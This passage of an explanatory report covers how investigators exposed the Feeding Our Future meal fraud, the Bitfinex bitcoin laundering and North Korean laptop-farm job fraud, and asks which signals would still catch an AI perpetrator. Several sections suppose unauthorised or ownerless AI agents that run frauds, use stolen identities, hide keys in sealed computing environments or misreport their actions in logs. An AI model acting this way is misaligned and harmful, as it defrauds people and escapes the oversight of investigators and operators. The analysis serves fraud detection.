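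The department had also demanded records supporting 104 sites' March 2021 claims. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor later reviewed the files for 28 of them. Thirteen sites had claimed exactly the same number of meals every day, six or seven days a week, for the whole month. Some files contained receipts for car washes. The department still paid all 28 sites, a total of $10.1 million. The auditor chose these sites because they or their suppliers appeared in indictments, so the other files may have looked better. But the department had the same 28 files the auditor reviewed.

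Officials said they paid because the lawsuit had made them cautious and the Department of Agriculture had told them that perfect attendance was possible under the pandemic rules. They also believed they had to prove that a sponsor knew its claims were false, which was difficult without its bank records. The auditor accepted that these difficulties were real but pointed out that officials could have visited the sites. Their department maintains that its oversight met the required standards. It kept paying until 20 January 2022, when the FBI searched Feeding Our Future's office, eight months after opening its investigation.

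### Checking one restaurant's claims

Safari Restaurant in Minneapolis received $12.1 million for 3.9 million meals, twice the volume of any other Feeding Our Future site, according to the Star Tribune's *Secret camera shows Safari could not have fed thousands of kids daily*. Before the pandemic, the restaurant's revenue was about $600,000 a year. By July 2020 it claimed to feed 5,000 children a day, seven days a week, which would have required serving one child about every nine seconds for twelve hours without a break.

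A plausibility check compares a claim with something the claimant does not control. The FBI hid a camera at Safari and counted an average of 40 people a day over six weeks, as FOX 9's *FBI surveillance video does not show 1,000s of meals served* reported from the trial. During December 2021, when agents were filming, the restaurant claimed to be feeding about 3,500 people a day, according to Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site:

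people claimed ÷ people seen = 3,500 ÷ 40 ≈ 88.

Each visitor would have had to collect food for 88 people. The possibility that parents collected for several children doesn't come close to explaining this, and neither do the boxes that the FBI sometimes saw people loading into vehicles.

Officials could have made rougher checks without a camera. A restaurant in Willmar claimed to feed 2,000 children a day, nearly half of the about 4,200 children in the city, according to *In the alleged Feeding Our Future scandal*, an article from the conservative think tank American Experiment. In Shakopee, the school district was delivering food to some of the same housing sites as the ring. The district averaged 25 meals a day at one of them, according to *Trial I · US v. Farah* (2024), an unofficial summary of the testimony. The ring claimed between 400 and 1,000 a day at each site.

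The growth in claims was another warning. Claims through Feeding Our Future rose from $3.5 million in 2019 to $199.5 million in 2021, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Feeding Our Future Claims by Site ($ Amounts)*. That is a 57-fold increase, or about 660% a year. Uber averaged 226% while it was growing fastest, according to *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, an essay by McKenzie, a payments specialist. The essay gives a lower figure for Feeding Our Future, 578%. An honest sponsor might also have grown quickly while schools were closed, so the growth was a reason to inspect the sites rather than proof of fraud.

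### From the meal programme to apartments in Nairobi

The camera showed that Safari's claims were false but could not show who had profited from them. For that, investigators needed bank records. Pauline Roase, an FBI forensic accountant, examined 3,000 accounts, Sahan Journal reported from the 2024 trial of seven people connected with Empire Cuisine, a small restaurant and shop in Shakopee. One of the routes she traced had four steps:

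1. The state paid programme money to Partners in Quality Care, another sponsor.
2. Partners paid ThinkTechAct, a nonprofit that claimed to feed children at about two dozen sites. Its bank account had been inactive for two years until February 2021, when Partners began depositing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prosecutors called it a shell, meaning a company with little or no real business.
3. ThinkTechAct wrote large cheques to Empire Cuisine and a related company, marking them as payments for programme food.
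4. Money from cheques marked in this way went to Kenya by wire transfer. It paid for a $725,000 investment by Abdiaziz Farah, Empire's co-owner, in five apartments to be built in Nairobi.

Each transfer could look normal to the bank that handled it. Sponsors pay sites, sites pay food suppliers, and restaurant owners sometimes invest abroad. Roase could see the whole route, and she also looked for spending that was missing. Empire had received $25 million of programme money but spent only about $3 million on food, including tea and coffee for its own customers. (MPR News' *FBI number crunchers track taxpayer cash to house, vehicle purchases* (2024) put the money received at $30 million.)

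Defence lawyers argued that their clients had served real food and that making a profit was legal. They showed jurors a $38,710 invoice from a food distributor. When asked, Roase said the amount was not significant "in the grand scheme of things."

The records also gave prosecutors evidence of intent. Many of the companies that received the money were created shortly before their first payment. Roase told the jury that people who simply wanted to pay themselves could have used their own accounts, without the trouble of creating a company. In the college admissions case, a bank record could not show whether a parent believed a payment was a donation, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for spending money marked for children's food on apartments.

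The records also showed spending much less visible than a new car. MPR News reported that Farah's business partner, Mohamed Ismail, was accused of using programme money to pay off the last $137,000 of his mortgage.

In January 2022, well before the trial, the FBI could already use the records to describe in its search warrant applications how ThinkTechAct had received $16 million in 2021 and passed more than $11.5 million of it to companies affiliated with Empire, according to Sahan Journal. Prosecutors also relied on witnesses. Apartment managers testified that they had seen few signs of anyone giving meals to children at their buildings. A former Feeding Our Future employee, who had pleaded guilty and was cooperating, described helping people set up fake sites.

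### Charges and sentences

A jury convicted Bock and Salim Said, Safari's former co-owner, in March 2025. Bock was sentenced to 500 months, or more than 41 years, according to the IRS's *Feeding Our Future ringleader sentenced to 500 months* (2026). She is appealing. The 68th conviction came in July 2026, when a man pleaded guilty to a fraud of more than $330,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota's *Pelican Rapids Man is 68th Defendant to be Convicted* (2026). By September 2026, prosecutors had charged 79 people, according to FOX 9's *Man sentenced to 5 years for running fraudulent 'Stigma-Free' meal site* (2026).

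Other sentences have been much shorter than Bock's. Abdimajid Nur, of the Empire group, got ten years and was ordered to repay $47.9 million (IRS, *Feeding Our Future defendant sentenced to 10 years in prison*, 2025). Abdinasir Abshir got six and a half years, and his sentence took into account that he had approached a cooperating witness during Bock's trial (IRS, *Lakeville man is 23rd defendant to be sentenced*, 2026). Two men sentenced later in August got 65 and 36 months (IRS, 2026). In October, Abdi Nur Salah got 33 months (McClallen, *Man Gets 33 Months for Role in $250 Million Feeding Our Future*, 2026).

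### How a suspicious activity report works

Banks look for changes like the sudden deposits in ThinkTechAct's account. Typically, software raises an alert and an analyst compares the transactions with what the bank knows about the customer. There may be a good explanation, such as a large new grant to a charity. If the analyst cannot find one, the bank files a suspicious activity report that describes the people, the payments and the reasons for suspicion.

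In the United States the report goes to FinCEN, where investigators at other agencies can search it. A bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of spotting them. It does not need to know what crime is involved, and it must not tell the customer about the report. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot find out whether any bank filed one about ThinkTechAct.

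American firms file several million reports a year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. Preparing one takes about two hours on average and up to 21 hours in complex cases, according to benchmarks cited in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025). In Denmark, firms submitted more than 80,000 reports in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to official figures given in the same paper. Presumably far fewer led to a conviction, since a follow-up may involve only a few checks.

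### Whether the reports are worth their cost

Sceptics judge the system by its effect on crime as a whole. Axelsen and colleagues cite Pol (2020), who estimated that authorities worldwide seize less than 1% of illicit money. They also cite Nazzari and Reuter (2025), who found little evidence that money laundering had become harder or more expensive despite heavy spending on compliance.

That spending exceeded $200 billion in 2023, when illicit flows were an estimated $3.1 trillion. If Pol is right, the authorities seized less than $31 billion of that, so firms spent at least six times as much on compliance. Both totals are uncertain, because nobody can count illicit money directly and some of the cost estimates come from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. Axelsen and colleagues were developing an automated compliance system, so they also had an interest in showing that the current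 system works badly.

The authorities point instead to cases that reports helped to solve, such as the Chilean trading fraud. Most of the reports in that case would have looked useless on their own, so a low follow-up rate can understate their value. A report can also go unread for years until an investigator searches for a name in it. But FATF and FinCEN choose which successes to publicise, so their examples cannot show how many reports were a waste of time.

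The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Nazzari and Reuter conclude that the system mainly produces intelligence rather than preventing laundering, and FATF and FinCEN value that intelligence. The reports can help investigators catch particular rings while making little difference to total laundering. The seizure rate cannot show whether that justifies the cost, because a report may help convict someone whose money is already gone.

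Automation could make reports easier to produce without making them more useful. Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype in which AI agents investigate alerts and draft reports. They tested it on 816,227 trades of digital collectibles, which set off more than three million alerts. If banks used such systems to file more reports, investigators would still have to find time to read them.

### What identity checks add

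If an AI system had invented the meals claimed at Safari, it might have written more convincing attendance lists than the ring did. But the FBI's camera would still have shown a nearly empty restaurant, and bank records would still have shown the programme payments and very little spending on food.

| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
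| Thousands of meals claimed at a quiet restaurant | The claims | None | Yes |
| Millions received but little spent on food | Bank records | None | Yes |
| Names on the accounts | The account holders | Legal identity | Yes, but the names might belong to other people |
| Apartments and a paid-off mortgage | The account holders | Appetite | No, though it might buy other things |
| Testimony about fake sites | A former employee | Fear of prison | No, but people it dealt with could testify |

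Investigators relied on the names in the bank records to identify the culprits. Suppose someone had opened ThinkTechAct's account with the stolen identity of a bus driver in Ohio. Roase could still have exposed the fraud by tracing the payments and showing that nobody had bought enough food. But the account would have led agents to a bus driver who had never heard of the programme, and they would have had to find the culprit some other way, perhaps through whoever owned the apartments. If an AI system had spent the money on computing instead of apartments, the supplier's customer record might have had the bus driver's name on it too.

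Identity checks are meant to prevent this. American banks must collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and take steps to verify them. When a company opens an account, the bank must generally also identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company. Identity checks and related customer monitoring make up about two-thirds of firms' spending on financial crime compliance, according to Axelsen and colleagues.

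In Minnesota, identity checks did not prevent the fraud, because many of the people involved used their own names or companies they had registered themselves. The checks did help investigators trace accounts to real people afterwards. More careful fraudsters keep their own names off records that will become evidence, and McKenzie describes a thriving market in other people's identities. The RentAHuman advertisement for verified accounts would fit that market.

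An identity check can produce leads even when the customer's name is false. An AI system has no identity documents of its own, so to open an ordinary bank account it needs to use a real person's identity or invent one that gets past the bank. Someone whose identity was stolen may notice and complain. Someone who sold or lent an account can describe who took it over, though perhaps only by a username. The bank may also have a photograph, a phone number and the internet addresses from which the customer logged in. Like the courier's messages, these leads may not identify whoever was in charge.

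Investigators can also connect accounts without trusting the names on them. McKenzie notes that fraudsters often share incorporation agents, postal addresses, accountants and lawyers. If twenty new companies use one mailbox and start claiming for meals in the same month, they probably belong to one operation, even if the owners are all fictitious. That evidence may be enough for a bank to freeze the accounts, but not for prosecutors to charge anyone.

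How much the name on an account helps investigators depends on the kind of AI perpetrator. An AI-assisted criminal faces the same checks as any other fraudster and has the same reasons to use someone else's account. An unauthorised agent that used its company's account would leave the company's real name on every payment, and a bank that found an agent operating a customer's account would know which customer to ask. An ownerless AI would probably use an account in a stranger's name. If it used only cryptocurrency, the public record would show addresses but no names.

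The state could stop the payments without knowing who was behind the claims, and it did so for a month in 2021. It resumed them after Feeding Our Future took it to court. An AI with no owner could not sue in its own name. It would need a real organisation to sue for it, and investigators could question that organisation's directors and lawyers.

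## The Bitfinex theft: blockchain tracing and seized files

Unlike a bank account, a bitcoin address has no name attached, not even a stolen one. US agents still identified the couple who were spending bitcoin taken in the 2016 hack of Bitfinex, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and recovered most of the stolen bitcoin. The case involved hacking and money laundering rather than a fraud ring, but the court papers describe the tracing and seizure in unusual detail.

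In February 2022, the federal tax investigator Janczewski set out the evidence against Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a married couple in New York, in *Statement of Facts*.

### From the stolen coins to a selfie

In August 2016 a hacker broke into Bitfinex's network and moved 119,754 bitcoin to an outside wallet in more than 2,000 transfers. The coins were worth about $71 million at the time and over $4.5 billion by early 2022. A wallet is a set of addresses, roughly like anonymous account numbers, each with its own private key.

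Anyone could see where the stolen bitcoins were on the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger. Most stayed in that first wallet for more than five years. From about January 2017 the rest began to move in small amounts, and some went into accounts at AlphaBay, a dark web market where vendors sold drugs and stolen financial data. The couple used AlphaBay to break the trail, because a market holds its customers' coins together and the ledger does not show which deposit each withdrawal came from. Janczewski does not explain how agents matched the deposits to the withdrawals, but AlphaBay closed in July 2017 and the agents may have had its internal records.

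From AlphaBay, coins went to six accounts at an American exchange. All six had email addresses from one provider in India, and so did two more accounts at the exchange. The accounts were in the names of people with no connection to the couple. In early 2017 the exchange asked the holders of seven accounts for more identification. When it got no answer, it froze the accounts, which contained about $186,000, without learning who controlled them. The accounts also looked like one person's, because overlapping groups of them shared internet addresses, were opened around the time of the hack, and converted bitcoin into currencies designed to hide their users.

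Some coins had left before the freeze. Withdrawals from several of the accounts passed through a series of private addresses, merged, and on 13 February 2017 reached an account in Lichtenstein's name at a second American exchange. He had opened it in January 2015, a year and a half before the hack, and verified it with his driving licence and a selfie. He also used it to buy gold, and gave his home address for delivery.

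Agents eventually traced stolen money to more than a dozen accounts in the real names of Lichtenstein, Morgan or their companies. They also traced very small purchases, including a $500 Walmart gift card that someone bought in May 2020 with coins from a group of addresses connected to the couple. The buyer used a Russian email address, but the internet address belonged to a cloud company in New York, whose records showed that Lichtenstein was renting it. Part of the card's balance was then spent on orders in Morgan's name, for delivery to the couple's home.

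### Grouping addresses

A "cluster" is a group of addresses that analysts believe belong to one wallet. The simplest way to find one is to look for payments that draw on several addresses at once. Suppose a launderer has 3 bitcoin at address A and 2 at address B, and wants to pay a car broker 4.5. The payment needs coins from both addresses, so it needs both private keys, which one person probably has. The remaining 0.5 bitcoin goes back to the launderer as change, often at a new address, C. If the analyst can tell that C received the change, the analyst adds C to the cluster.

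A peel chain is a long series of such payments. Each one sends a small amount somewhere, often to an exchange, and moves the remainder to a new address. In the Bitfinex case, one withdrawal of 4.863 bitcoin split into 1.102 and 3.759, and the 3.759 then split into 0.720 and 3.039. The two parts of each split add up to the amount before it, apart from small fees. Enough splits would defeat someone following the coins by hand, but software can follow thousands.

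To put a name to these addresses, investigators need the coins to reach a business that has checked its customer's identity, such as an exchange with a copy of a passport. If coins move from address C to an account there, the exchange can tell investigators who opened the account, and the cluster connects that person to A and B as well.

### How tracing can go wrong

Several people sometimes combine their coins in one transaction, in which case A and B have different owners. An analyst can also mistake the payment for the change, and end up following the car broker's money instead of the launderer's. Small doubts add up over a long trail. If an analyst followed ten links and had a 95% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, the chance that the whole trail was right would be

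0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The 95% figure is invented, and Janczewski gives no measured error rate for the real tracing. But his case relied on several trails that led to the same couple, and the accounts at the first exchange also shared features unrelated to the ledger.

He also disclosed that private companies had supplied information and might have had a financial motive. Bitfinex had offered up to 5% of any property recovered, or up to about $180 million for the coins agents seized in 2022. The government said it took this into account when vetting the leads.

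Working backwards from the couple's accounts, agents found that much of the bitcoin had come from two accounts in Russian names at another exchange. Those accounts had received only Monero, a currency designed to hide who is paying whom, and the bitcoin ledger could not show where the roughly 20,000 Monero had come from. To link these accounts to the couple, agents had to rely on similarities with the couple's earlier accounts, which had also used privacy currencies and whose holders had also stopped replying when an exchange asked questions. One of the supposed Russian holders abandoned about $155,000 rather than provide a bank statement.

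Morgan's own explanation helped the agents because the ledger contradicted it. In 2019 she told an exchange that her husband had given her the cryptocurrency in 2014 and 2015. According to the ledger, most of what her accounts received had come from the two accounts in Russian names, which dated from November 2017. The contradiction did not prove that the money was stolen.

Lichtenstein and Morgan pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the tracing. A much larger seizure may get more scrutiny. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) describes some $3.5 billion of bitcoin that left its owner's control in December 2020, in what looked like the biggest cryptocurrency hack ever. Almost five years later, the US government revealed that it had the coins, by then worth over four times as much. Prosecutors allege that the coins are the proceeds of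 a criminal empire run by Chen Zhi, a Chinese tycoon, but have not said how the government got them. The public ledger had shown the transfer all along, but not who the new holder was.

### The file of private keys

Tracing identified suspects, but the agents could not seize the coins without the private keys. The email address on Lichtenstein's exchange account led them to a second email account, whose provider also stored files for him. In 2021 they obtained a copy of those files with a search warrant. Many were encrypted, and the agents could not decrypt the most important ones until about 31 January 2022.

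One file listed 2,000 addresses with their private keys. Every address either held only coins from the hack or had never been used. Within a day or so, agents had used the keys to take 94,636 bitcoin, worth $3.629 billion, or 79% of the coins stolen in 2016. A court issued the seizure warrant a few days later, on 4 February. The agents presumably did not wait for it because anyone with another copy of the file could have emptied the wallet in minutes.

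The other files were better evidence of what Lichtenstein knew. The ledger shows transfers between addresses, but not whether the sender knew the coins were stolen. A spreadsheet contained logins for six of the eight suspicious accounts at the first exchange, with the note "FROZEN". A folder named "personas" held identity documents for numerous people, and a text file named "passport_ideas" had links to dark web vendors apparently selling passports. Lichtenstein told exchanges he was an early investor, but an honest investor would have little reason to keep other people's identity documents. In a case with more accomplices, seized messages can also show who gave the orders.

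Lichtenstein tried to destroy some evidence after the theft by deleting access credentials and log files from Bitfinex's network, according to the Justice Department's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency*. But he could not delete anything from the blockchain, and he would have lost the coins if he had deleted every copy of the keys.

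### Sentences, and the argument over the coins

Both defendants pleaded guilty in August 2023 to conspiring to launder money, and Morgan also admitted conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the Justice Department's *2016 Bitfinex Hack*. Lichtenstein got five years in prison in November 2024. Morgan got 18 months, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2024). Lichtenstein admitted the hack, but prosecutors could not charge him with it because the time limit had expired.

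Prosecutors argued that nobody was legally a victim of the crime the couple had admitted, because the hack came before the laundering. They still proposed to return the coins in the main wallet to Bitfinex, as the plea agreements allowed. Some former customers objected that the coins had been theirs. After the theft, Bitfinex had cut every customer's balance by about 36% and issued tokens for the loss. Customers could sell the tokens, redeem them for cash or exchange them for shares, but some say that this did not fully compensate them.

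In April 2025, Judge Kollar-Kotelly awarded Bitfinex $0 in restitution. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), she left ownership to be decided in a separate proceeding. Sixteen customers had filed claims in time. Their claims for bitcoin total about 4,270 coins, or 4.5% of the main wallet, so Bitfinex could still receive nearly all of the bitcoin in that wallet.

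The ledger cannot settle that dispute because it shows coins leaving Bitfinex's addresses but not which customer they belonged to. The judge thought some claimants might need Bitfinex's own records to find that out. The government has most of the stolen bitcoin. Bitfinex's expert connected about 109,700 of the forfeited bitcoin to the exchange, or 92% of what Lichtenstein stole.

### Freezing coins without the keys

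Investigators do not need the keys to seize coins that a company controls. An affidavit from the Justice Department (2025) describes an account at the exchange Binance that held about 10,000 SOL, another cryptocurrency. Binance froze the account in January 2024. That April, a foreign agency took more than a third of the coins, which it could trace to a victim outside the United States. The rest, worth about $1.1 million, was still in the account in June for American agents to claim.

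Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can often freeze or confiscate them even when the holder keeps the private keys. In one forfeiture case, the Justice Department found two addresses with about $868,000 in Tether's stablecoin, and the FBI arranged for Tether itself to provide the money. Bitcoin has no issuer, so this would not have worked on Lichtenstein's wallet.

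Announcements about recovered cryptocurrency can be misleading because they combine assets at different stages of recovery. Frozen coins cannot move, but a court may still release them to the suspect. The government holds seized coins, often for years, before a court decides who owns them. It had held the Bitfinex coins for more than three years when Kollar-Kotelly declined to award them. After a recent theft from Binance, the FBI seized more than $1.2 billion, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The Justice Department puts recoveries at $2.9 billion, but Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that this figure combines frozen, seized and returned assets.

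### AI agents with wallets

AI agents already hold cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes toolkits that give an agent a wallet and let it trade. One agent was supposed to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. In a hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent starts a pyramid scheme.

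The ledger would record that scheme's payments just as it recorded Lichtenstein's. He used computer programs to automate his transactions, so the agents in his case were already following transfers made by software. What gave him away was mostly what he did at either end of those transfers:

| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
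| Transfers of stolen coins | The blockchain | None | Yes |
| Exchange account with a licence and selfie | Lichtenstein | Legal identity | No, though it might use another person's identity |
| Goods delivered to the couple's home | Morgan's shopping account | Appetite, and a body living at an address | No |
| Rented internet address | A cloud company's records | Legal identity | Yes, but the customer's name might be false |
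| Private keys in stored files | Lichtenstein's cloud account | None | Yes, wherever it kept them |

Marino and Juels are more pessimistic about tracing than the Bitfinex case suggests. They argue that addresses without names make it very difficult to connect a scheme to a person, and that nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. Irreversibility hurts victims, but it also means nobody can erase the evidence. When agents arrested the couple in 2022, they were still using transactions from early 2017.

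Marino and Juels accept that people can be identified when they exchange cryptocurrency for money or goods. Lichtenstein and Morgan made such trades repeatedly because they wanted dollars, gold and things from Walmart. An AI agent buying only computing power might need far fewer trades, especially if its supplier accepted cryptocurrency directly, and the trail might then end at an invented name. If the agent spent from somebody else's wallet, the trail could lead investigators to the wrong person.

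Investigators may also not realize they are looking for software. Marino and Juels think harmful activity by AI agents could be hard to distinguish from human activity on the blockchain. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can freeze coins whether a person or an AI agent controls them, but neither can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet. Launderers still use stablecoins, so the issuers' power to freeze them evidently has limits.

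### Logs in place of a seized phone

The AI counterpart of Lichtenstein's cloud account would be an agent's logs, the notes it saves for later sessions, and the passwords and keys it uses. Investigators could learn more from these than from a phone, because a good log records every step and when it happened. Someone who commits fraud with AI agents also has to give them instructions, and a written instruction to collect identity documents for new accounts would be at least as incriminating as a file called "passport_ideas".

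The collusion experiments showed that an agent's account of its own actions needs checking. If the agent moved cryptocurrency, investigators can compare its log with the blockchain, which neither the agent nor its operator can edit.

But logs are useful only if somebody has kept them. Investigators obtained Lichtenstein's files about five years after the hack. If a company deleted its AI agents' logs after 30 days, investigators who heard about a theft in the second month would find no logs from the day it happened. Private keys are likely to last longer, because a person or an AI system must keep them somewhere to be able to spend the stolen bitcoin.

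Whether investigators can get the keys depends on who else has access to them. The operator of an unauthorised agent may be able to send the coins back the same day. With an AI-assisted criminal, investigators may have to get past encryption first, as they did with Lichtenstein.

An ownerless AI might be running on a hijacked computer, which police could seize if they found it. Marino and Juels describe a harder case, in which the AI runs on a decentralised network of sealed computing environments designed to stop even the hardware's owner from reading what is inside. Developers can already run agents this way. Police could find the right machine, serve its owner with a warrant and still not get the keys. If they switched it off and no other copy of the keys existed, the coins would remain visible on the ledger, but nobody could spend or return them.

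## North Korean remote workers: a fraud run from beyond the reach of arrest

The North Korean government has deployed thousands of workers to take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. Agents could arrest Lichtenstein and Morgan because the couple lived in New York, but they cannot arrest the government behind this scheme. Many of the workers live in China or Russia, where American police cannot easily arrest them, watch them or persuade them to inform on their bosses. An AI system with no owner would be out of reach in much the same way. Investigators have mostly gone after the Americans who help the workers and the computers, bank accounts and websites the scheme depends on.

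### How a worker in China gets an American salary

Suppose a company in Chicago advertises a remote programming job. A North Korean in China applies using the stolen identity of a man from Ohio and gets through the interviews. The company mails a laptop to an address in Arizona, where it thinks its new employee lives. The woman at that address plugs in the laptop and installs software that lets the worker control it from China, so the company sees an American internet connection. She also receives his wages, keeps a fee and sends the rest abroad. If she does this for many workers at once, her home is called a "laptop farm".

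North Korea has roughly 3,000 such workers abroad and another 1,000 at home, who bring in $250 million to $600 million a year, according to estimates in SecurityWeek. The US Treasury puts the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million, the law firm Baker McKenzie reports. North Korea's government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what the workers earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

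Like the universities that admitted Singer's fake athletes, the employer may not notice any loss, because somebody is doing the work it pays for. That changes if the worker steals data and demands a ransom, as some have done. The man in Ohio has more reason to complain, because the tax authorities may think he earned a salary in Chicago.

### Christina Chapman's laptops

Christina Chapman was short of money and living in a trailer without running water when she was drawn into laptop farming, according to AARP's *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*. She worked with the overseas workers from October 2020 to October 2023 and eventually ran a laptop farm from her Arizona home.

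The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) summarises the court documents. Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a car maker. They used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. They also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, mostly without success.

Agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She had kept notes of the company and identity associated with each laptop. She needed them to run the farm, but they also showed investigators which companies the workers had deceived. She had sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

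The jobs paid $17.1 million in all, according to Fortune (2025), or about $55,000 per company. Many of the jobs were therefore probably short or part-time. Chapman received some of the wages directly into her own bank accounts and forged payroll cheques made out to the stolen identities. She charged the workers $176,850 for her help, about 1% of the total. (Fox News says she took at least $800,000, but the judge ordered her to pay the smaller sum.)

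The IRS does not explain what led investigators to Chapman. According to the blog Frank on Fraud (2025), which retells a Bloomberg story, a company already looking for North Korean workers noticed unusual network behaviour on an employee's laptop. The laptop was in Arizona, but somebody thousands of miles away was controlling it. The company traced the traffic as far as China and then lost it. The blog says this led investigators to her, while Fox News says investigators noticed dozens of remote employees with the same Arizona address. Both could be true. Investigators do not reach the people who did the work in either account.

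Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to aggravated identity theft and to conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. That July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

The US government had meanwhile offered up to $5 million for information about three of the workers and their manager. CyberScoop lists the workers' aliases as Jiho Han, Chunji Jin and Haoran Xu. A helper who hopes to trade information for a lighter sentence, as Tobin did, has much less to offer if she knows the people she worked for only by aliases.

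### The searches of 2025 and the prosecutions of 2026

In June 2025, the Justice Department announced that agents had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized 29 bank accounts and 21 websites. The FBI had searched eight of the 29 sites in October 2024, according to figures in The Record. The next large operation came in September 2026, when agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas.

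| Search | Places | Devices found or seized | Devices per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
| June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | 6 or 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because Chapman's case was one of the largest of its kind and some of the homes in Texas may have had no laptops. But the trend fits the FBI's observation that the workers now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops at each, so that they lose less when agents find one.

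In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four Americans and a Ukrainian who had supplied identities. Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced in 2026 for helping workers get jobs at more than 100 companies using at least 80 stolen identities, which brought in over $5 million. Kejia Wang got 108 months, six more than Chapman, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Prosecutors had asked for eight years for Zhenxing Wang, according to Bloomberg Law's *Feds Want 96 Months for Man Behind North Korean IT Worker Scheme* (2026).

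On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an indictment in Ohio charging 14 people over jobs at more than 70 companies. The jobs had earned the workers about $3 million. Police arrested the two Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena. Ten of the others were in China, and the court has kept the last two names secret. The department would not say whether the case was connected to the searches in Texas (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

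Some helpers lend their own names instead of hosting other people's laptops. Court Watch describes a nail technician named Vong who earned about $30,000 a year at a spa in Maryland. In 2022 his income rose to more than $400,000 because he was also paid 15 salaries by technology firms and government contractors. Anyone who saw all his pay together would have been suspicious, but each employer saw only the salary it paid. Vong told the FBI that a man had contacted him and arranged to do the work. The man was in China, and the FBI has never publicly identified him.

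### What exposed the workers

Identity documents can expose a fraudulent worker before he is hired. The FBI advises employers to look for misspellings and to contact former employers and schools directly, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea’s Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025). A stolen identity passes some of these checks because it belongs to a real person with a real work history.

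Interviewers and colleagues sometimes notice that the person does not fit the paperwork. In June 2025 someone applied to Nisos, a security firm that had been helping clients deal with this fraud for two years. He claimed to be an AI architect in Florida with more than ten years' experience. His CV matched the job advertisement suspiciously well, though an ordinary employer might have seen only a good candidate. Nisos kept investigating him and found a laptop farm in the United States.

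After hiring someone, a company can look for signs that he controls his laptop from elsewhere, such as remote-access software or a device that relays the keyboard and screen over the internet. CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' networks for these workers, helped the FBI with the operation in Texas. Security software can also detect what a worker does on the laptop. KnowBe4, which trains companies' staff to recognise scams, hired a North Korean in 2024 and found out when his new laptop began loading malware. The company said he took no data, Cyber Daily reports.

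Shipping addresses and payment accounts look suspicious when someone compares several employees and finds that they share them. A single laptop sent to Chapman's house looked normal, and so did a single salary paid into her account. Many of the jobs came through staffing agencies, which were better placed than any one employer to see that several people shared an address. Getting caught can also create new warning signs. The FBI says the workers change bank accounts, addresses and social media profiles unusually often, partly because companies keep banning them.

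| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in identity documents | The applicant | Legal identity | Yes, if it applied under a person's name |
| A suspicious CV or interview | The applicant | A face, a voice and a past | Possibly, with different mistakes |
| Signs of remote control | The company's laptop | A body in another country | Yes, if it worked through a hosted laptop |
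| Many employees at one address | The helper | A body, living at an address | No, but a helper would |
| Several people's wages in one account | The helper's bank | Legal identity | Yes, if a helper lent it the account |
| Malware | The company's laptop | None | Yes |
| Recordings of the worker's screen | The worker | A relationship with a boss | Probably not |

Of these signals, only the interview and the screen recordings clearly needed a human on the other end. The FBI says most of the workers must record their screens so their bosses can check each day's work, which means almost all of them copy company data even if they never planned to steal any. The operator of an AI agent could read the agent's logs instead. The other signals came from the laptop, the helper or the paperwork, and would be much the same if an AI agent held the job.

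None of them is reliable alone, because honest remote workers also move house, use remote-access software and make mistakes on forms. As with living beyond one's means, most people who show any one sign are honest, but combining signs helps. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 remote employees are North Korean, and that each warning sign appears in 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. Fewer than 1% of the people showing any one sign would be North Korean. If a company acted only when three signs appeared together, and the signs were independent, the numbers would be:

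- North Koreans flagged: 100 × 0.8³ ≈ 51
- honest employees flagged: 99,900 × 0.1³ ≈ 100

About a third of the people flagged would now be North Korean, which is enough to justify a closer look, though the company would miss nearly half of the North Koreans. Real signs are not independent, since an employee who is travelling might show several at once. The FBI recommends combining signs in this way but warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees.

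### Workers who cannot do the job without AI

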